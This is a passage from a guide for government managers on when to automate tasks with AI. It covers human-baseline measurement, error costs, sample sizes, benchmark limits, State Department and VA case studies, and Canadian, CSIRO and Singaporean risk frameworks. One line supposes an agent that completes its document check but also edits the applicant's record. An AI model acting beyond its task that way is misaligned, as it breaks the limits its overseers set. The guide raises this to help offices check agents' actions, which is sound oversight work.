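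If the conditions hold, Coglianese and Lai would compare AI with the present process on how well each does the task, how each treats the people who use the service, and how each affects society more broadly. How much accuracy an agency can give up to save money depends on the task. They thought the Postal Service might accept a few more missorted letters if sorting became much cheaper, but that the same trade-off would not apply to identifying safety risks on offshore oil rigs.

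### Two objections to the comparison

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, agree that people often decide badly but deny that this is a reason to prefer machines for decisions about people's lives. In their view, comparing human and machine decisions is comparing "apples and oranges, not rotten apples to fresh ones". Software gives more weight to whatever can be counted, so using it to make a decision changes what the decision is about. They compare this to the ranking of law schools, where a formula that the schools consider crude and unfair has great influence because a single number is convenient.

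Part of this objection is out of date. A scoring formula would have ignored a charity's letter explaining that a flood destroyed its records, but a language model can read it. The objection also applies, however, to measuring how well people do the task. An office that records only speed and accuracy will not notice that its staff were patient with confused applicants until the system has replaced them.

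There is good evidence that people and AI make different mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested people and 18 AI models on elementary questions. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models were weak at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Across 19 question types, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for the models (correlation −0.64).

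Offices build their checks around human mistakes, and AI systems can make different ones. A supervisor in the invented grants office may recheck the arithmetic in a budget, but probably wouldn't think to check whether someone had read a handwritten date correctly. A system with the same error rate as the staff could do more harm, because more of its errors would get past the existing checks. The manager should therefore read through the errors as well as count them.

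The other objection is that a system can score well by copying past mistakes. Suppose staff have wrongly treated scanned signatures as missing in 5% of applications. If the office uses its old decisions as the answer key, a system that repeats the mistake scores 100% and one that follows the rule scores 95%. Michigan's fraud findings would have made a very poor answer key, because reviewers later reversed so many of them. The office needs to work out the correct answers without relying on its old decisions.

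### How to measure the human baseline

For the document check, the grants office could proceed like this:

1. Write down what makes a result correct. A budget form might count as present if it is the current version, has an authorized signature and appears anywhere in the application.
2. Draw a random sample of finished cases, leaving out those that ordinary software will handle. Set the original results aside.
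3. Have two experienced people judge every case separately, without seeing each other's answers, the original results or any AI output.
4. Record how often the two disagree, and have a third person settle those cases using the written definition. The settled answers become the answer key.
5. Score the original staff results against the key. This gives the human error rate.
6. Run the AI on the same cases, with the same documents that staff had, and score it against the same key.
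7. Record the time and cost of both, including any later checks.

The human error rate should come from the original results because people who know they are being tested usually work more carefully than in a busy week. To measure speed, the office should record working time and waiting time separately. If a check takes 20 minutes but the application waits nine days for someone to start it, hiring one more person might help applicants as much as AI would.

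The rate at which the two reviewers disagree shows how far to trust the key. If they disagree on 24 of 400 applications, or 6%, one of them must be wrong on each of those 24, because an application is either complete or not. Their average error rate is therefore at least 3%, and it is higher if they sometimes make the same mistake.

Agreement of 94% also sounds better than it is. If 85% of applications are complete, two people who each marked 85% of them "complete" at random would agree 74.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

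*kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.76*

A kappa of 0 means that the reviewers agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 means that they always agree.

Vendors sometimes claim "human-level" accuracy but say little about the humans. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, complained that machine-learning researchers had no standard way to measure human performance in such comparisons. Reporting is still poor. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests of how well AI models interpret images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated how long the people had. A manager can borrow questions from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology: how many people took part, what qualifications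 they had, how they were recruited, and how their test differed from the AI's.

Even a good comparison goes out of date. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run experiments on how access to AI changes people's performance. The experts warned that models can change during a study and that people in the group without AI can easily get access to it. The grants office should record which version of the model it tested, ask whether staff used a chatbot on the sampled cases, and repeat the test when the vendor changes the model.

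### Weighing false approvals and false refusals

In the document check, a false approval passes an application that lacks a document, and a false refusal lists a document as missing when it is there. Here are invented results for 400 applications, of which 60 were incomplete:

| | Staff | AI |
|---|---|---|
| False approvals, out of 60 incomplete applications | 12 | 2 |
| False refusals, out of 340 complete applications | 4 | 8 |
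| **All errors** | **16 (4%)** | **10 (2.5%)** |
| **Cost, at $100 per false approval and $2,000 per false refusal** | **$9,200** | **$16,200** |

The AI makes fewer errors but does more harm, because it makes twice as many false refusals, which hurt charities. The manager can see this without knowing exactly how much harm each kind of error does. The AI makes ten fewer false approvals and four more false refusals, so it does less harm overall only if a false refusal is less than two and a half times as harmful as a false approval.

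The office could change the result by having someone verify every document listed as missing. The AI flagged 66 applications, so at five minutes each and $60 an hour, this would cost $330. If the check caught every false refusal, which is optimistic, the AI's total would fall to $530. The same check on the 52 applications that staff flagged would reduce their total to $1,460. The manager should compare whole processes, including their checks, and consider improvements to the staff's process as well as the AI's.

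### How many cases are enough

The sample of 400 is too small to show whether staff or the AI make fewer errors. Suppose they never erred on the same application. Then staff alone got 16 applications wrong and the AI alone got 10 wrong, for a total of 26. A fair coin tossed 26 times would split at least that unevenly about a third of the time. By a standard calculation, the AI's true error rate could be anywhere from about 1 percentage point higher than the staff's to 4 points lower.

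Before testing, the manager can estimate how many cases the office needs. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), with a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two error rates:

*cases per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

The 7.85 comes from the two percentages in the standard. With error rates of 4% and 2.5%, each group needs about 2,200 cases. Halving the gap between the error rates roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

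Testing staff and AI on the same applications reduces the number needed, because one set of 2,200 serves for both. The set can be smaller still if staff and AI tend to fail on the same hard cases. For instance, if both get the same 1.5% of applications wrong, about 1,200 are enough. An office may only need to know that a cheaper system isn't much worse than its staff. About 800 applications would then give it a good chance of ruling out that the AI is more than one percentage point worse, provided the true rates are as above.

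A system that makes no errors in a test may still make them in use. If its true error rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance of getting 300 cases in a row right, so a perfect score on 300 cases doesn't rule out a rate of about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible error rate after a perfect test is 3 divided by the number of cases.

Rare errors are very hard to measure. The grants office makes 400 payments a year, and its staff get about one in 400 wrong. An AI system would have to make 1,200 correct payments in a row, which would take three years, to show that it was at least that accurate. The office could test the system on old payments, but these probably include few attempts at theft. It would have to make up some attempts, such as forged requests to change a bank account, and real thieves may use methods it didn't think of.

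### Why published test scores can't replace a local test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. Benchmarks help to narrow down a list of products, but they don't give an error rate for the office's own task.

Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, designed their benchmark to show one reason. It has 544 questions in groups of four closely related ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. In a stricter test, models answered each question four times and passed a group only if all 16 answers were correct. The same five models passed an average of 85.8% of the groups. Small differences between models grew under the stricter test. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter test.

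These scores don't show that people are more reliable. Individual people correctly answered 90.8% of the questions they tried, a lower share than the best models got on a single try, and nobody tested people 16 times. The choice of questions also affected both figures, because the researchers kept a group only if at least three of four people had solved its original question, and kept a question only if at least one earlier model had failed it. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would misread an ordinary grant application.

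Not every task needs 16 correct answers in a row. If the grants office checks each application once, the single-try rate determines how many applicants get a wrong result. Consistency matters more when two charities submit nearly identical applications and expect the same treatment, or when an AI agent must get many steps right to finish one case.

The office can test this by running each sample case several times, with small changes in wording. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed every time and half from answers that varied between tries. The office could send cases with varying answers to a person, but repeated runs will not expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

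*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over two years of releases. It measured whether an agent gets the same outcome each time it repeats a task, copes with reworded instructions and software faults, can predict when it is likely to be wrong, and avoids severe failures. The score for getting the same outcome is *(2p − 1)²*, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds in nine runs out of ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

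They left severity out of the overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the rest. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise says that most agent failures are benign and a few are catastrophic, and advises checking every action an agent took as well as its final result. An agent that finds the missing budget form but also edits the applicant's record has failed, even though its list is correct.

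Benchmarks also rarely resemble government work. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 1,300 papers on agent benchmarks. No benchmark combined realistic public-sector tasks that depend on one another, as they do in an office, with scores for both cost and fairness between groups. About 21% of the papers reported cost, 1.9% reported fairness, and only one paper reported both.

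A language model did most of the labeling in that review, and the researchers checked it on a sample of 54 papers. They argue that the model generally applied the criteria more leniently than they did, so their finding that nothing qualified should hold. But it marked public-sector relevance less often than the human labelers did (15% against 24%), so it may have missed some relevant benchmarks. A manager should ask the vendor which of the criteria its preferred benchmark meets, rather than conclude that no useful tests exist.

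### The State Department's declassified cables

The State Department had an unusually good baseline for reviewing diplomatic cables for declassification. An executive order automatically declassifies permanent historical records after 25 years unless a reviewer finds a reason to exempt them. State's reviewers had been reading the cables one by one, and the number of cables was growing each year. Because cables have a uniform structure and each decision was either "declassify" or "exempt", the department had many comparable past decisions.

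According to the American Historical Association, data scientists trained a model on the reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then tried it on more than 78,000 cables from 1997. FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning* reports that the model's decisions matched the reviewers' 97% to 99% of the time and that it cut staff hours by at least 60%. Eric Stein, the official in charge, said at an event covered by Federal News Network that some of the disagreements were problems with the data, not review decisions. The system cost $400,000 to develop and saved about half a year's work, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Leadership program inspires an AI revolution at the State Department*.

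In 2023 State used the model on the 1998 cables, which nobody had reviewed yet. Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*, a poster by the department's own staff, describes the process. The model gave each cable a score between 0 and 1. A score near 0 meant "declassify", a score near 1 meant "exempt", and anything in between went to a person. At first the model was unsure about 39% of the cables. After reviewers checked a random 2.5% of its confident decisions and the team retrained it, it was unsure about only 8%. Reviewers checked these decisions:

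| What reviewers checked | Cables checked | Expected agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declassified by the model, first check | 1,587 | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Exempted by the model, first check | 1,427 | 81.4% | 86.9% |
| Declassified by the model, second check | 2,037 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Exempted by the model, second check | 405 | 85.0% | 58.1% |

When the team investigated the 58.1% agreement, it found that reviewers had misinterpreted the declassification guidance. The problem was resolved after the team went over the policy with them. Agreement measures only whether the model and the reviewers give the same answer, so a low figure can come from the reviewers' errors as well as the model's. The team noticed the problem because it had written down the agreement it expected before checking.

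The State Department accepted the model's decision on 80% of the cables and saved more than 80% of the time that reading them all would have taken. People still read every cable that the model marked for exemption or classified with low confidence. The department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports that the model had reviewed 450,000 cables by June 2024 and that people would always remain part of the process.

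The overall agreement rate is less impressive than it looks, because State declassified 98% of the 1998 cables. A program that declassified everything would have matched 98% of the final decisions and released every secret. The more useful figure is the 0.5% disagreement in the second check of cables the model had declassified. State accepted the model's decision on about 800 of every 1,000 cables, so reviewers would probably have withheld about four of those. State exempted only about 20 of every 1,000, so four more is a substantial number, and the department can't take back a cable once it is public. All of these figures come from State, and they don't measure how much harm any released cable could do.

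### The Veterans Affairs contract-review tool

In early 2025 an executive order gave the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) 30 days to review its contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at DOGE with no experience in health care or government, wrote a tool that used a language model to label contracts "MUNCHABLE", meaning that VA could cancel them. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, obtained the code and reported in June 2025 that he had finished the first version on his second day. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

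VA's press secretary said that, as far as the department knew, "this sort of review has never been done before", so there were no past decisions to test the tool against. The instructions didn't define a correct result either. ProPublica analyzed them and found that the model was supposed to spare "direct patient care" and "core medical" services but wasn't given enough information to identify them. It was given only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. The model flagged internet service for VA offices and maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, even though it had failed to extract any details from the lift contract.

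The instructions included some corrections for past errors, but only for cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Nobody seems to have corrected it for flagging too many. If a team looks for only one kind of error, the tool will get better at avoiding that kind and may get worse at avoiding the other.

One part of the work, finding the value of each contract, did have a right answer. The model estimated that about 1,100 contracts were worth $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were in a public database, so a programmer could have looked them up without AI, or checked 50 of the model's answers against the database in an afternoon.

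Lavingia acknowledged that the tool made mistakes and said that VA staff later corrected the contract values. He and VA said that people reviewed contracts before canceling them. Reporters found that VA had canceled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, but they couldn't tell how much the tool had influenced those decisions. In a follow-up, ProPublica reported that Democratic staff of a Senate committee had counted 655 cancellations in all and said that VA's own lists contained significant errors.

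The human process was not good either. Before Lavingia arrived, VA employees sometimes had only hours to defend a contract in 255 characters or fewer. A careful comparison might have shown that the tool did no worse, but it would also have shown that neither process was good enough. Coglianese, who had argued for comparing AI with people, was among the experts who criticized the tool. He told ProPublica that deciding which work VA could do itself "calls for a very sophisticated understanding" of medical care, management and staffing.

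VA could have had two contracting experts separately judge the same 100 contracts. If they had agreed on most of them, VA would have had an answer key. If they had disagreed on 40, VA would have learned that "munchable" wasn't yet defined clearly enough to automate.

### When there is no agreed right answer

Some tasks produce disagreement however well the office defines them. These are invented figures for the cases that remain after ordinary software has handled the easy ones:

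| Task | What makes the result correct | How often two people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Routing mail | The message reaches someone who can act on it | 3% |
| Checking for missing documents | The list matches the application | 6% |
| Answering questions | The reply follows the rules and fits the applicant's situation | 12% |
| Rejecting ineligible applications | The rules bar the applicant | 10% |
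| Releasing payments | The amount and account match the approved award | 1% |
| Suspending accounts | An intruder had access | 30% |

People disagree most about suspending accounts, but the office can still measure accuracy on this task because an investigation usually shows later whether there was an intruder. The office can score both staff and AI against that finding. Much of the disagreement about applicants' questions may come from unclear rules, which the office can rewrite.

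When the panel picks the winners, though, nobody can check later who was right, because nobody sees what a rejected charity would have done with the money. Suppose two panel members disagree about 35% of the applications near the cutoff, and an AI system disagrees with each of them equally often. By that measure, the system performs as well as a person. But it might favor polished writing, and it would do so for every applicant, while five panel members with different preferences can argue and partly offset one another. The office can look for such a preference by rewriting some applications in plainer language and seeing whether the system's choices change, but it can test only for the preferences it thinks of.

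The lack of an answer key is a reason for care even if the system is very capable. The office can't show that the system does better than the panel, and may not notice if an update makes the system worse. It also can't prove to a rejected charity that the decision was correct, though it can offer a reason and a person who is responsible for the decision.

Coglianese and Lai's argument still partly applies here, because it is also unfair if a charity's chances depend on which panel member reads its application. A single model may treat similar applications more consistently. But it does so by applying one set of priorities to everyone, such as favoring rural charities over urban ones, and those priorities should come from officials with the authority to set them.

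A manager can find out which kind of disagreement the office has by having the two reviewers compare their decisions after judging the cases separately. If rereading the rule settles most of their differences, there was a right answer and someone had missed it, as happened with the State Department's cables. If they agree on the facts and the rule but still reach different decisions, the office shouldn't use either person's answers as the answer key.

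## Combining the ratings to sort tasks

By this point the manager has rated each task's criticality and reversibility and measured the human baseline, but these findings can conflict. In the invented grants office, wrong payments are rare but can't be undone, while wrong answers to applicants are common but mostly harmless. Several published tools turn such findings into a decision, and they differ most in how they treat a task that is dangerous in one respect and easy in every other.

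### Canada's four levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts government systems into four levels. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about the public and, according to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, systems that only support an officer who makes the final decision. This scope is broader than that of the American "principal basis" test.

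| Level | Score | Likely impact | Can the system decide without a person? | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | Yes | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | Yes | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | No, a person makes the final decision | The head of the department |
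| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | No, a person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The last two columns follow the directive's 2023 text. The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, partly to strengthen senior officials' accountability, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

A questionnaire sets the level, although the descriptions suggest that a manager picks it by asking how bad and how lasting the harm would be. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Data counts for up to 55 points, impact for 52, the project for 22, the system for 17, the algorithm for 15 and the type of decision for 8. The 20 impact questions cover reversibility and duration, among other subjects. The secretariat chose each question's points by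 judging how significant the question was compared with the others (Kaye, 2024, *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*).

The level depends on the total score, so a system that makes very harmful decisions can still get a low level. A system with the maximum score for impact and zero everywhere else would have 52 of 169 points, or 31%, which puts it at Level II, where it can decide without a person. A real system is unlikely to score zero everywhere else, since decisions that can ruin someone usually involve personal data.

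Safeguards can lower the level further. Another 41 questions, worth 77 points, cover measures such as consultation, data quality, appeals and privacy. If a department earns at least 80% of these points, the tool cuts the project's risk score by 15%. A project at 58% falls to 49%, which moves it from Level III to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. An audit trail and an appeals process are worth having, but irreversible harms remain irreversible even with them in place.

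### The CSIRO rubric

*Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes a shorter tool built at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The tool has 18 questions and three outcomes: automation, "augmentation" (AI informs a person who decides) and "collaboration" (a person and AI work toward a decision in repeated exchanges). An answer scores 0 if it favors automation, 2 if it favors keeping a person involved, and 4 if it favors collaboration. The researchers multiply each score by a weight.

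| What the questions cover | Answer that adds no points | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task involve a decision? Does it need knowledge that is hard to write down? | No | 1 |
| How many steps and pieces of information are there? How much do outside conditions change, steps depend on one another, and cases vary? How much information or understanding is lacking? | Low | 1 |
| Do workers need to know what happened in the task? Do they use its skills elsewhere? | No | 1 |
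| Do workers have too much to do? | Yes | 3 |
| Would a mistake have serious consequences? | No | 3 |
| Is there a social or ethical reason for a person to decide? Do workers value doing the task by hand? | No | 2 |
| Does the organization need to do much more of the task, or do it faster or more cheaply? (Two questions) | Yes | 1 |
| Must the present accuracy be maintained? Does the task call for a new product or discovery? | No | 1 |

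The researchers tried the rubric on nine tasks, three each from growing protein crystals, annotating genomes and digitizing biological collections, using answers from interviews with 24 experts. Photographing specimens scored 16, the lowest total, and was the only candidate for automation. The researchers assigned the five tasks that scored between 24 and 30 to augmentation and the three that scored 35 to collaboration. They had set no cut-offs beforehand and looked for clusters afterwards, so a manager who scored a single task at 21 wouldn't know whether to automate or augment it.

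The totals followed difficulty more than danger. The researchers rated photographing specimens as high-stakes, yet it was the one task they sent to automation. They rated none of the six crystal and genome tasks as high-stakes, and kept a person in all six. (Their published answers and weights also give 12 for photographing specimens, not 16, so the totals deserve less trust than the questions.)

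The same would happen with releasing payments in the grants office. The task involves a decision (2 points), a mistake is serious (6) and the current accuracy has to be maintained (2), but the task is simple, routine and dull. A plausible total is 10, below even the corrected figure for photographing specimens, so the rubric would favor automating the office's most dangerous task.

Some of the questions are also out of date. People were thought better suited to complex or varied work partly because older systems failed whenever conditions changed, but current models handle much more variety. The accuracy question counts against automation because the researchers assumed that people already do the task accurately. If a test shows that AI makes fewer harmful mistakes than the staff, the need for accuracy is a reason to automate.

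Irons and colleagues acknowledged these problems. They thought a social or ethical reason to keep a person on a task might rule out automation whatever its total score, and that following the scores strictly could be too simplistic. They suggested the rubric might be most useful as a list of what to find out before designing a system.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Under the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's media and telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), an organization considers how severe a failure would be and then how likely it is, without using a points system. Severity depends on how much error the work can tolerate, what sensitive data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether its actions are reversible. Likelihood depends on the agent's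 autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the system, exposure to untrusted material, and how much an outside supplier controls.

The organization also chooses among four degrees of human involvement, adapted from Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy. A person can approve every action, approve significant steps while working alongside the agent, approve only critical steps, or just observe and audit afterwards. IMDA doesn't specify which degree to use for each combination of severity and likelihood.

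One of its case studies fills that gap. Dayos, a company that sells automation software, put an AI agent on its own IT help desk. The company first rated every type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of requests | Harm and reversibility | Examples | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
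| 1 | 60% | Low harm, fully reversible | Password resets, requests for access | The agent acts once the user confirms, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate harm, partly reversible | Correcting how two systems exchange data | The agent proposes a fix, and an engineer approves it |
| 3 | 10% | High harm, limited reversibility | Security changes, releases of new software | People do the work |

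A program manager could copy this scheme in an afternoon, but it is vague about mixed cases, such as a task where a mistake would be severe but easy to undo. The tiers also don't show how the third question affected the result.

The "fully reversible" rating for password resets in the top row is also doubtful, because it covers only the account itself and not what someone can do with it. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can reset it again, but nobody can take back what the impostor read in the meantime. Asking the user to confirm doesn't help, because the impostor would be the one confirming.

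A May 2026 paper from the research organization RAND, *Automating Knowledge Work*, rates criticality, accuracy, novelty and observability.

### Adding up points or letting one bad rating decide

Canada and CSIRO add up points. Dayos's tiers are closer to cut-offs, where one bad rating is enough to restrict what the system may do. To compare the two approaches, suppose a manager rates two tasks from 1 (safest) to 5 (most worrying):

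| | Criticality | Irreversibility | Error rate | Difficulty of checking | Sum | Product | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 25 | 5 |
| Task B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 81 | 3 |

Both tasks total 12, but a mistake in Task A could do serious, permanent harm, while Task B has middling ratings throughout. Adding the ratings lets a good one offset a bad one, but being easy to check doesn't make up for irreversible harm if the check comes too late to prevent it.

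Multiplying the ratings is worse because it makes Task A look much safer than Task B. Multiplication works in the formula for expected yearly loss because dollars and error rates are real quantities. In the grants office, a wrong payment costs 25 times as much as a harmful wrong answer, but ratings from 1 to 5 can differ by at most a factor of 5.

Weighting the ratings can put two tasks in the right order and still give different tasks the same score. If criticality and irreversibility count double, Task A scores 22 and Task B scores 18, which is the right order. But a task rated 4 on criticality and irreversibility and 3 on the other two ratings also scores 22, the same as Task A.

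A weakness of cut-offs is that one mistaken rating can decide the outcome. Suppose a safe task has a 10% chance of wrongly getting the worst rating on each question, independently. The chance that at least one question wrongly restricts the task is 34% with four questions and 85% with 18. In a points system, such errors partly cancel out. A method based on cut-offs should therefore have few questions, each important enough to restrict a task on its own.

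Cut-offs can also miss moderate risks that add up, which is the best argument for Canada's approach. An office can deal with this by using cut-offs to decide what a system may do, and points to decide which permitted projects to start first or review most often. A mistake in the points then wastes time or money but doesn't remove a safeguard.

### Six questions in order

The following questions combine ideas from several sources. Their focus on harm, reversibility and practical oversight comes from Dayos's three questions and the descriptions of Canada's levels. The idea that one answer can overrule the rest comes from Irons and colleagues' caveat. The comparison with present performance comes from measuring the human baseline, and the AI Fit Assessment has a similar test. Nobody has tried out the questions as a set.

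1. Does a law reserve the decision for an official? If so, AI can at most assist. If the office also may not give the system the case files, leave the task to people.
2. Can the office tell a right result from a wrong one? Two experienced people should mostly agree when they judge cases separately, or later events should settle who was right. If neither is true, AI can at most assist.
3. What is the worst that one fault could credibly do? Include a late result, an error repeated until someone notices it, and misuse of everything the system can reach. If the harm is high, or federal rules make the use high-impact, the task needs great care.
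4. Could the office undo most mistakes before the harm became permanent? If not, the task needs great care, unless the harm is low.
5. If the task needs great care, can a person or another safeguard stop a harmful mistake in time, at a cost the office will keep paying? If not, redesign the task or use AI only to assist.
6. On the office's own cases, does the system, together with its checks, do no more harm than the present process? If it does more, or nobody has tested it, use AI only to assist until it passes.

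If the answers to questions 1 to 4 impose no restriction and the system passes the test, the office can automate the task with routine spot checks. The test comes last because it costs the most and must include any checks the earlier answers require.

"At most assist" also allows for not using AI. The panel's choice between two deserving charities, for instance, can't be checked against a correct answer. The office could let AI summarize the applications but could reasonably leave the choice itself entirely to people.

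### Sorting the grants office's tasks

The table below assumes that the office's lawyers found no law reserving any task except payments, and that each system passed its test with the checks shown. Like the office, both assumptions are invented.

| Task | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Routing mail | Automate | A misrouted letter does little harm, and staff can find it before rejections go out. The system can only move messages between queues |
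| Checking for missing documents | Automate with great care | The list can lead to a rejection, which makes the use high-impact. Someone verifies every document listed as missing |
| Answering questions | Automate with great care | An applicant who misses a deadline can rarely recover. Staff approve answers about deadlines and eligible costs, and sample the rest |
| Rejecting ineligible applications | Automate with great care | A wrong rejection can close a charity. A specialist confirms the reason in the application before the letter goes out |
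| Releasing payments | Use AI only to assist | A certifying officer is legally responsible for every payment. The system flags mismatches and changed bank details |
| Suspending compromised accounts | Automate with great care | An intruder can copy files within minutes, so waiting for approval is more dangerous than a wrong lock. The system locks the account, and a person reviews it within the hour |

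Mail routing would need great care if the system's account could also edit grantees' bank details.

For applicants' questions, cost determines how many answers staff approve. If an approval takes five minutes and staff time costs $60 an hour, approving all 50,000 answers would cost $250,000 a year. If a fifth of them concern deadlines or eligible costs, approving only those would cost $50,000. That is worthwhile if these answers cause most of the $600,000 expected yearly loss. The office should check whether they do by following up with a sample of applicants who got wrong answers.

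Rejections could easily be sorted the other way, because the cases that ordinary software can't settle require interpretation. If the lawyers decided that only an employee may interpret the rules, AI could at most assist.

The outcome for suspending accounts conflicts with Dayos's scheme, which leaves all security changes to people. Following that scheme would be a mistake in this office, because the response to an attack at two in the morning would have to wait until someone woke up. Locking and unlocking an account are both security changes, but wrongly unlocking one lets an intruder back in, which is worse than shutting a colleague out for a few hours. The system should therefore be able to lock accounts but not unlock them. Someone could trigger false alerts to get accounts locked and stop payments, so the system also needs a limit on how many accounts it can lock before a person steps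 in.

### Redesigning the document check

Four of the six tasks need great care, and each will take up staff time indefinitely. Before accepting that, the manager should check whether a different design would avoid the restriction.

The document check needs care because staff use its list when they reject applications. Suppose the system instead wrote to the applicant as soon as the application arrived: "We couldn't find your budget form. Please send it or tell us which page it is on." Staff would no longer use the list to reject anyone. If a document still seemed to be missing at the deadline, a specialist would search the application from scratch.

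Wrongly listing a document as missing now costs the applicant only a short reply. In the invented test of 400 applications, the office valued each such error at $2,000. If it now costs $20, the comparison changes:

| | Staff | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missing documents overlooked, at $100 each | 12 | 2 |
| Documents wrongly listed as missing, at $20 each | 4 | 8 |
| **Cost of errors** | **$1,280** | **$360** |

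The AI now causes less harm than the staff, even if nobody checks its list. The task moves from "automate with great care" to "automate" because the harm is low, the applicant can correct the mistake within days, and the list is no longer the basis for a rejection.

The new design depends on applicants having time to reply. A message sent the next morning is too late for someone who applies an hour before the deadline. The office could allow a few extra days to supply a missing document, if its rules permit, or have a person check the last-minute applications. It also has to confirm that applicants see the messages in time, because many of the people accused of fraud in Michigan did not see theirs.

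### Whether two people would reach the same answer

The trial by Irons and colleagues is one of the few to measure how often raters agree. Two researchers scored each task separately before comparing notes. They gave opposite answers, such as "yes" and "no", on about 20% of the scores and were one step apart on another 15%. They agreed exactly on the remaining 65% or so.

The raters reached this level of agreement under favorable conditions. They belonged to the team that wrote the rubric, had detailed interview notes, and had practiced on one task and adjusted the wording together. Program managers using an unfamiliar questionnaire would probably agree less often. The researchers settled opposite answers by discussion and averaged answers that were one step apart, so the final totals don't show how uncertain the ratings were.

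The six questions could be just as unreliable. If two people agreed on each question 80% of the time, independently of the other questions, they would agree on all six only 26% of the time. They would reach the same outcome more often, because different answers can lead to the same restriction. With so few questions, it is also easy to see which one caused a disagreement. Two people should answer separately and then compare their reasons. If one rates a wrong rejection as moderate and the other rates it as high, they may be imagining different charities, and the office should find out which kind is typical.

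When the raters still disagree, the office should use the more cautious answer until it has better evidence. That makes unnecessary restrictions more likely, so someone should set a date to review the decision.

### Whether a manager can steer the result

A manager who wants to automate a task can influence the result of any of these tools. In Canada, the executive responsible for a program is also responsible for completing its assessment. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that prioritizes unemployment insurance cases, the department answered that the system would be "Very effective" at meeting clients' needs, which added no points. The answer may well be right, but the department was judging its own project.

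Not knowing an answer can also lower a project's score, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know. A project with 45 points scores 26.6%, which puts it in Level II. If the department says it doesn't know the answers to questions worth three of those points, the project drops to 24.9%, in Level I.

Canada has checks against understated scores. Departments must publish the final results, repeat the assessment before the system goes live, and be ready to provide evidence for their answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) also requires outside experts to review projects at Levels II to IV. But a project avoids that review if understated answers place it at Level I, so the check is missing where understating a score avoids the most scrutiny. In 2024, the Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive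 on Automated Decision Making* proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve each assessment before publication. This would make a senior official accountable for the assessment, but the same official also runs the program.

Cut-offs are in one way easier to manipulate, since changing a single answer from "high" to "moderate" can remove a safeguard. But that change is easier to spot than small changes across a long questionnaire, where a manager can adjust ten answers by a point each without making any of them look unreasonable. A claim that an intruder in the payment system would do only moderate harm is easy to challenge.

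The office can make steering harder by having someone outside the program answer the questions about harm and reversibility, preferably someone who handles complaints. It should also treat "don't know" as the worst answer, at least when deciding whether to switch the system on. Canada's more lenient rule makes some sense at the start of a project, when much is unknown, but not just before launch. A manager who dislikes AI can also steer the result by rating every task high. A written reason for each answer lets someone challenge those ratings too.

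### Whether any of these tools improves outcomes

None of these methods has been shown to improve how automated systems perform. Canada's directive has been in force since April 2019 and requires departments to publish information on how well their systems work. Around the end of 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page still listed its guidance on that reporting as "upcoming". Even complete reports would not show whether the systems would have performed worse without the assessment.

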